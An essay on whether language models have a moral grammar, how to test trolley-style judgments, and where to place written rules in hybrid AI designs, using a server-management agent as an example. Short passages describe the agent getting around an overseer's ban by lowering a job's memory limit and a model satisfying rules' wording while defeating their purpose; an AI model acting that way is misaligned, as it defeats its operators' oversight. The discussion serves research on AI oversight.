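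A defender of the idea that models learn a moral grammar could attribute the refusals to performance, and the fact that rewording the prompt removes them is independent evidence for this. The same explanation doesn't work for o3-mini's answers to Footbridge, since the model refused neither of the prompts in the table and still gave mixed verdicts on both. Himmelreich notes that models may have no stable underlying disposition and may simply construct an answer to each prompt, but his data don't settle the matter.

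A model's stated reasons need not be the ones that produced its verdict. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) analysed explanations for more than 600 trolley scenarios. Advanced models gave more deontological reasons when the scenario was balanced and more consequentialist ones when it was not. The models might have applied different principles in the two kinds of scenario, or they might have reached their verdicts some other way and then produced reasons to fit.

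In Mikhail's early experiments, people agreed more in their verdicts than in their explanations. Farid and colleagues found nearly the reverse in language models. Verdicts varied a good deal with the language, while the explanations, all from a single model, mostly appealed to good outcomes in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were most common. Another language model sorted these explanations, and an expert checked only 40 of them, so the details are uncertain. But if a model can give the same kind of reason for different verdicts, the reason alone does not explain the verdict.

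In one of its settings, *CORDA* adds a ranked list of rules to Footbridge, including a ban on direct physical harm and an instruction to minimise the number of people harmed. A model that then rejects pushing may only be following these rules, so its answer does not show whether it has a moral rule of its own.

### A cleaner test

A better experiment would use stories that a model cannot have seen, in pairs that contain the same words and differ only in structure. Suppose gas is leaking towards a laboratory where five people are working. An officer can turn a valve that diverts the gas into a storeroom where a technician is asleep. It will then flow to the laboratory unless the ventilation shuts down. The storeroom has one sensor that detects gas and another that detects when a person stops breathing.

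- **Harm as a means:** the breathing sensor shuts down the ventilation, and the gas sensor only writes to a log.
- **Harm as a side effect:** the gas sensor shuts down the ventilation, and the breathing sensor only writes to a log.

In both versions, the officer turns the same valve, the technician dies and the five live. In the first, her plan works only if the gas harms the technician, while in the second it would work just as well if the storeroom were empty. Mikhail's rules forbid the first act and permit the second, but a model that reacts only to alarming words should treat them alike.

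One pair of stories would not be enough to show whether a model has a general rule. Repeating a story shows how consistent the model's answer to that story is. But 100 answers from one model are not like answers from 100 different people, and Himmelreich warns that standard statistical tests treat them as if they were. To find a general rule, researchers would need to test the same structure in many settings, such as floods, power grids and computer networks. *R.U.Psycho?* does some of this by retelling the trolley problem as an airplane crash, although a model may still recognise such a famous structure. A program could generate new stories from causal diagrams before each test, so that they would not already be in the training data.

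Researchers could then change one feature at a time. To test how the model treats action and omission, they could make the valve about to turn automatically, so that the officer only has to leave it alone. To test whether the model weighs outcomes, they could swap the five people and the technician.

In separate conversations, researchers should also ask whether the officer saved the five *by* harming the technician. This linguistic probe would help them tell whether a model misread the story or lacks the rule. They would need to count refusals separately, and they should repeat the whole test in several wordings and languages and on more than one date.

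People should judge the same stories as the models. On the Moral Sense Test, approval of Loop and Man-in-Front differed by only 16 percentage points, so a model that always forbade the first gas story and always permitted the second would match Mikhail's rules better than it matched people.

### Looking inside the network

A model's verdicts alone can show at most that a rule fits them, not that the rule guides the model. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the internal activity of a small Meta model. The study used 54 moral prompts, including 31 trolley problems with one life against five. These varied either the mechanism for diverting the trolley or who the people were. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the trolley problems, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11.

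The researchers used a tool that lists the neurons most active on each prompt, each with a short AI-written description. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these was typically third on the list for the trolley prompts and ninth for the other prompts. Some other neurons near the top had descriptions related to the mechanism, such as levers. Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that incidental words of this kind determine which neurons are most active, and that this may change the verdict.

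Their study could not test that hypothesis, because they observed the neurons without altering them. A network could also represent something morally important through many neurons whose descriptions never mention ethics.

Dasdan and colleagues also summarise three studies that go further. One found patterns of activity that correspond to broad moral concerns such as care and fairness, and changing those patterns changed the model's output. The other two examined a model's normative stance and how models correct their own moral answers. None of these four studies looked for a pattern that marks harm as a means, so they provide no evidence that such a pattern exists or produces verdicts. The two gas stories would suit a search for one because they share the same vocabulary, so a consistent difference in activity would have to come from how the words relate to one another. Researchers could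 then transfer that activity from one story to the other and see whether the verdict changed accordingly.

### Learning from text and the innateness claim

If a model passed these tests, it would show that a general learning method can acquire the means/side-effect distinction from some body of evidence, since nobody gave the model moral rules at the start. That would refute the claim that the distinction cannot be learned in principle, but not Mikhail's poverty argument, because models learn from far more text than any child hears, and some of that text states the principle of double effect outright.

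Delphi illustrates the difficulty. Jiang and colleagues found that it reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of its training examples, which is fewer than 2,000 judgments and no more than a child might well hear. But the network had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary writing, which is full of praise, blame and excuses, and most of the judgments it had to predict were simpler than the one about the technician.

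Another problem is that, if UMG is true, the people who wrote the training text have an inborn moral grammar that shapes their verdicts. A model could learn the pattern in those verdicts without having the faculty that produced it. Similarly, the fact that a model can learn to write grammatical English does not show that English speakers were born without a universal grammar.

A more relevant experiment would train a network from scratch on roughly the amount and kind of speech that children hear, without any explicit discussion of means and side effects, and then test it on new pairs. Success would seriously weaken the poverty argument for this distinction, although the argument might still hold for other parts of Mikhail's system. If the network failed, that would prove little, because it would have learned only from transcripts, while children also watch people act, get hurt themselves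 and hurt others.

Finding that one model draws the distinction in all six languages would not support universality either, because the model uses the same network for every language and may have learned the distinction from English alone. The 42 countries that Awad and colleagues surveyed, by contrast, have partly separate histories.

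## Where a hybrid design should put its rules

A designer who suspects that quick moral verdicts already follow rules must still decide where to put the rules she writes herself. She could place them above a trained model that judges acts, build them into the fast process, or keep them outside the machine as a standard for checking it. Her choice affects what the machine can detect about an act and what an inspector can find out afterwards.

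### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

The usual terms for such choices come from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which divides strategies for building artificial moral agents into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In a top-down design, engineers encode an ethical theory or a set of principles, while in a bottom-up design, the machine acquires its moral tendencies through learning or simulated evolution. Yale Scientific illustrates Wallach's thinking with a robot that looks after elderly people. Its designers can foresee that a patient may refuse medicine and program a response, but as robots become more autonomous, designers can no longer anticipate every situation.

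Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, saw difficulties both in giving a machine philosophers' principles and in training it the way children develop. The principles often recommend incompatible acts or none at all, and no machine can calculate all the consequences of its acts. Moral development is unreliable even in children. Engineers who write constraints must also choose between hard ones, which the machine may never violate, and soft ones, which it may stretch for the sake of other goals. Mikhail's prohibition of battery is soft in this sense, because double effect can excuse a violation, but his condition that battery must not be the agent's means is hard.

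*Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up*, a chapter of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009), treats virtues as a hybrid of the two approaches. For instance, an engineer might describe honesty explicitly but let the machine acquire the habit from cases. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi replace the categories with a continuum. They find that popular techniques lie at its two ends, and they call for more designs in between. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still sorts methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, with Delphi among the bottom-up ones.

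The scheme classifies a design by where its moral content comes from, whereas the argument against the split is about where rules operate. Anthropic's Constitutional AI starts from written principles. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model uses them to criticise and revise its answers, trains on the revisions, and then trains on feedback that applies the principles again. The principles are top-down, but a learned network produces the final answers. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes roughly the opposite design, in which the agent learns a theory of moral reasons and an ethics module then reasons with that theory explicitly.

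### Three arrangements

In an overseer design, a learned judge gives a quick verdict on a proposed act, and an overseer with explicit principles can veto it. The ethics module just described is one example. Levine and colleagues also envisage a supervisory module that checks an agent's proposed behaviour against rules before the agent acts. They expect this to take less computation than working out everyone's interests. The design fails when the overseer lacks the information its rules require. For example, it may receive the judge's approval of a plan but no record of which events the plan depends on.

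An analyser design puts its rules in the fast process. One component turns the situation into a structured description, rules derive a verdict from it, and a slower process reviews difficult cases. *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains* (2025) describes a general pipeline of this kind, in which a neural network supplies features and another step translates them into facts for a rule engine. In *NAEL* (2025), a neural layer observes the situation and a reasoning layer excludes actions that violate ethical principles or are sufficiently likely to. The rules could distinguish means from side effects only if the facts included what depends on what in the agent's plan. The verdict can be no more reliable than the structured description, and a language model that translates a story into logic can easily omit something important.

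*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) offers another way to link slow review with fast action. Its deliberative system applies universal constraints but leaves room for cultural variation. When time is short, a machine can act on a learned approximation of that deliberation, so its fast component imitates an explicit process rather than people's quick verdicts.

In an audit design, the judge is again learned, but researchers extract the principles it seems to use and compare them with the stated ones. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, suggest something similar for human decisions. When hospitals run short of beds and ventilators, clinicians may follow implicit criteria that differ between clinicians. A learning algorithm could search past decisions for factors that influenced them but are missing from the official framework. Ethicists and clinicians, with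 input from the public, would then decide whether each factor is a sound criterion or a bias. Engineers could study a learned judge the same way, with the advantage that they can query it as often as they like.

| | Overseer | Analyser | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fast | The learned verdict | The rules, once the description exists | The learned verdict |
| What follows rules | The veto, and perhaps the judge | The verdict itself | The judge, if the extracted rule really guides it |
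| What people can inspect | The principles and the reason for each veto | The description, the rules and each step between them | The extracted rule and its conflicts with the stated one |
| Typical failure | The principles need facts that the overseer does not have | A wrong description leads to a wrong verdict | The extracted rule fits the tested cases but not new ones |

### Five jobs and a sixth

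A constructed example shows how the arrangements differ outside trolley cases. An AI agent manages shared servers for a hosting company. Five customers' jobs, meaning programs that the company runs for them, are about to crash because their machine is short of memory. A sixth customer's job has reserved memory on the same machine and reads its data from a second machine. The agent has two ways to save the five:

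- **Reroute:** it sends most of their load to the second machine. This saves them at once but overloads the sixth job's data connection, and the sixth job crashes.
- **Kill:** it ends the sixth job and gives its memory to the five.

Both plans save five jobs and lose one. In the first plan, the sixth job crashes as a side effect of rerouting, whereas the second plan uses the loss of that job to save the other five.

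| Change to the case | Does rerouting still save the five? | Does the kill plan still save the five? |
|---|---|---|
| The sixth job somehow keeps running and keeps its memory | Yes | No |
| The sixth job never existed | Yes | Its memory is already free, so nobody needs to kill it |

Imagining away the harm correctly separates the two plans, but imagining away the victim does not, because the five jobs would be safe without the sixth under either plan. The man who blocks the narrow footbridge in Greene and colleagues' story raises the same problem. A program should therefore remove the harm from the imagined case and leave the victim in it.

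Mikhail's prohibitions of bodily battery and homicide do not cover either plan, because the agent touches no one and no one dies. Under his principle of natural liberty, a machine with only these rules could therefore kill the sixth job. The company would have to add a rule, such as one against knowingly destroying a customer's work or taking a customer's reserved resources without consent. Double effect would then excuse rerouting if the five jobs mattered more than the one, but it would not excuse killing the sixth job. Killing it would become permissible if the sixth customer had bought cheaper capacity that the company may take back at any time, because she would have consented. Rerouting would become impermissible if the sixth job held a hospital's patient records and the other five only updated desktop wallpaper.

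A learned judge in an overseer design might approve both plans, because engineers kill processes and reroute traffic every day. If the overseer bans the command that kills customers' jobs, it will block the second plan, but the agent could get around the ban by lowering the sixth job's memory limit until the operating system shut it down. A rule against sacrificing one customer's work as a means would cover both methods. To apply that rule, however, the overseer must find out why the plan works. The judge's verdict does not contain that information, so the overseer needs its own analyser.

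The analyser design has an easier task here than with a trolley story, because the company's records already show how much memory each job uses and the agent's plan is a list of commands. The analyser can put the end of the sixth job on the main line of the kill plan and on a branch of the rerouting plan. But if the records don't show that the sixth job reads from the second machine, the rerouting plan will have no branch, and the agent will crash the job without weighing the loss.

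Engineers could audit the judge by giving it hundreds of matched plans that vary whether the loss is a means, how many jobs survive, what the sixth customer pays, and how the plan is worded. Suppose the judge approves of killing jobs on free accounts but rejects killing paid ones, while the company's stated policy is to treat all customers alike. The company could then retrain the judge or admit that it has a different policy. But first it should check that the judge is responding to the type of account. If most free jobs are small, the judge might be responding to size, and the extracted rule would fit the tests but mispredict the judge's verdict on a large free job. Testing plans that differ only in account type would help settle this.

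### When a slower review should overrule the rule

Levine and colleagues propose a standard for the slower process. They take the right decision to be the one that the affected people would agree to in an ideal negotiation. Real negotiations are expensive, so the machine approximates them with cheaper methods, from simulating a bargain to applying a rule saved from earlier bargains. It should choose the method with the greatest expected value:

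```
expected value = E[(gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × ... × gain to person N) - cost of the method]
```

Each gain is relative to what the person would have without cooperation. The product favours arrangements from which everyone benefits.

In the server case, the answer depends on when the imagined negotiation happens. Suppose each job is worth one unit to its owner. If the customers negotiate after the emergency has begun, five gain one unit each from either plan and the sixth loses one. The product of their gains is -1, and the sixth customer would refuse. If they negotiate beforehand, and each is equally likely to be the sixth, each faces a 5/6 chance of losing a job if the agent does nothing and a 1/6 chance if it intervenes. Everyone's expected gain is 2/3, so the product is about 0.09. On these figures, all six should accept a policy of sacrificing one job to save five, whether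 the agent reroutes the load or takes the memory. They might still reject the second method because reserved memory is worth little if the company can take it whenever others need it, but the calculation would then have to subtract that loss.

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models can switch between rules and simulated bargaining. Their main test had 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it can't reach the collaborator. In half the cases, following the usual rule led to the same answer as a negotiation would, while in the other half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule normally protects.

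When prompted to use rules, the models did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones, but wrote little. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but wrote the most. When prompted to first choose a method based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, they tended to use rules for easy cases and bargaining for hard ones, and wrote a moderate amount. Levine and colleagues labelled the answers themselves and counted the negotiated outcome as correct, so the near-perfect scores show that the models could carry out the method, but not that the method is morally right. The server case is also harder than their hard cases, because the sixth customer does not benefit from losing her job.

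### Which human judgments to copy

A learned judge that reproduced people's verdicts perfectly would also reproduce the ones they reject on reflection. A warehouse robot might treat pushing someone with its arm as worse than opening a hatch beneath him, because personal force affects people's verdicts. Allen and colleagues similarly pointed out that a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if an observer cannot tell its actions from a human's, might set too low a standard. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) trace part of the confusion to the word "values", which can mean what people happen to prefer or principles that someone could reasonably defend.

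Designers could use reflective equilibrium to choose between responses. They would start from considered judgments, the ones people make when they are calm, well informed and not swayed by self-interest. They would treat these judgments as provisional, compare them with principles, revise one or the other when they conflict, and copy the judgments that remain. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) had already applied this idea to AI by proposing algorithms that adjust in both directions, and *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) had combined the method with AI agents' own capacity for reflection.

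Awad and colleagues, including Mikhail, make it the basis of a research programme modelled on Marr's work on vision. In their version, researchers write moral principles as logic, formulas or code, measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public, and compare the two on test cases. When a principle and an intuition conflict, people must change or abandon one of them.

Awad and colleagues give the example of allocating donated kidneys. An algorithm that gives priority to patients in better general health might seem reasonable until tests show that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. The researchers would then state a fairness concern that had been implicit, revise the algorithm and test it again. Awad and colleagues also describe a way to approximate what the public would think under better conditions. Researchers ask people which features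 of a patient should count, such as urgency, and which should not, such as race. They then infer the weight of each relevant feature from people's choices between pairs of patients, train a system on those weights, and adjust it based on what unbiased participants would choose.

This procedure does not settle every conflict. A German commission on autonomous vehicles prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, although surveys found that the public would typically spare the young. Awad and colleagues leave open how to resolve such disagreements. They also warn that the researchers who would dominate the process come mostly from rich Western countries, and that hard-to-formalise concepts may be left out.

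In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) wants designers to test judgments and principles against background theories too, including findings from psychology. Those findings could give designers a reason to discard the effect of personal force. If people's reluctance to push someone comes partly from a system for planning bodily movements, as Greene and colleagues suggest, it is poor evidence that pushing him is worse than dropping him. Psychology gives no such clear reason to discard the means/side-effect distinction, though some participants in the 2006 experiment disowned that too. Two groups of careful designers could reach different equilibria, one that keeps the distinction for servers and one that counts only lost jobs. Brophy accepts that several equilibria are possible and thinks people can compare them by scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. He also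 stresses that the designers do the reflecting, since a language model has no beliefs to revise.

One argument for copying intuitions as they are, however, is that people could predict what the machine will do. A customer may never read the company's rules, but if the machine's judgments match her own intuitions, they will rarely surprise her. Awad and colleagues also note that a policy with strong ethical arguments behind it may be unworkable if the public rejects it outright.

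However, this argument only works where intuitions are stable and widely shared. People were closely divided over Loop on the Moral Sense Test, so a machine that followed the majority would surprise almost half of them. A machine that also copied order effects might judge the same server plan differently depending on which plan it had just reviewed, and nobody could predict its judgment without knowing what came before. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* treats predictability as a reason for explicit rules, which customers can read in advance. Even with rules, a language model is not fully predictable, because its output is partly random. Brophy therefore recommends aiming for reliability, meaning that the system is very likely to respect its constraints across many different prompts.

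Personal force is the difficult case because its effect on judgment is widespread, yet people disown it. A designer could base the machine's permissions on considered principles and use a model of intuition to predict people's reactions, which would help the machine decide what to explain. If the principles permit an act that most people will find alarming, the machine could warn them or ask for approval first. For example, the hosting company's agent might be entitled to end an interruptible job, but it could still notify a customer who is likely to feel that the company has stolen her memory.

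### Written principles for audit and correction

The ordinary split between a learned judge and written principles can be defended without assuming that intuition is unprincipled. Even if the judge follows rules of its own, people may need the written principles to find and correct its mistakes. The other motive in this defence of top-down approaches is scrutability, which means that people can examine how the machine reached its decision. If a customer asked which rule allowed the agent to kill their job, the company could answer without interpreting a neural network, provided that the agent actually used the rule in making the decision.

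Written rules are also easier to change. If the company begins to sell interruptible capacity, an engineer can add an exception for it in a few lines. She would need new examples to teach a learned judge the same exception, and would have to check that retraining had not changed its verdicts on other contracts.

A separate check also helps because two components may make different mistakes. Suppose the learned judge and the rule check would each miss 10% of the plans that should be rejected. If their errors are independent, 1% of the bad plans get past both, but the figure could be as high as 10% if both rely on the same incomplete record of which jobs depend on which machines. This is a reason not to base the rule check on the judge's own account of the plan. A company that can afford it should have the rule check work out the dependencies from other evidence, such as recent network traffic.

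Brophy doubts that a rigid rule-based "governor" can control a language model as its "engine". The model recognises patterns and may learn to satisfy the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose, much as the server agent could avoid a banned command by lowering a memory limit. He thinks such hybrids could work if people give the rules great weight but revise them when new cases expose a fault. He describes Constitutional AI as lacking this kind of revision because its principles stay fixed. Levine and colleagues cite a constitution that Anthropic published in 2026, so the written principles do change, but a new document does not by itself show that particular cases led to the changes.

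Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, raises the different objection that if engineers add principles to a finished intelligence, someone could remove them without making the system less capable. He explores whether a machine could instead learn to respond to ethically relevant features as part of learning to understand and cooperate with others, so that removing this sensitivity would damage its other abilities. His evidence from humans is only suggestive. Psychopaths, for example, tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves.

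If Railton is right, an overseer should not be a machine's only source of moral restraint, because a thief who copied the hosting company's agent could delete the overseer and keep everything else. But a moral response that is hard to remove is also hard to correct. If the judge had learned to treat free customers' work as expendable, and that attitude were tied to its general understanding of customers, the company might not be able to train it away quickly. A written rule could at least block decisions based on that attitude in the meantime.
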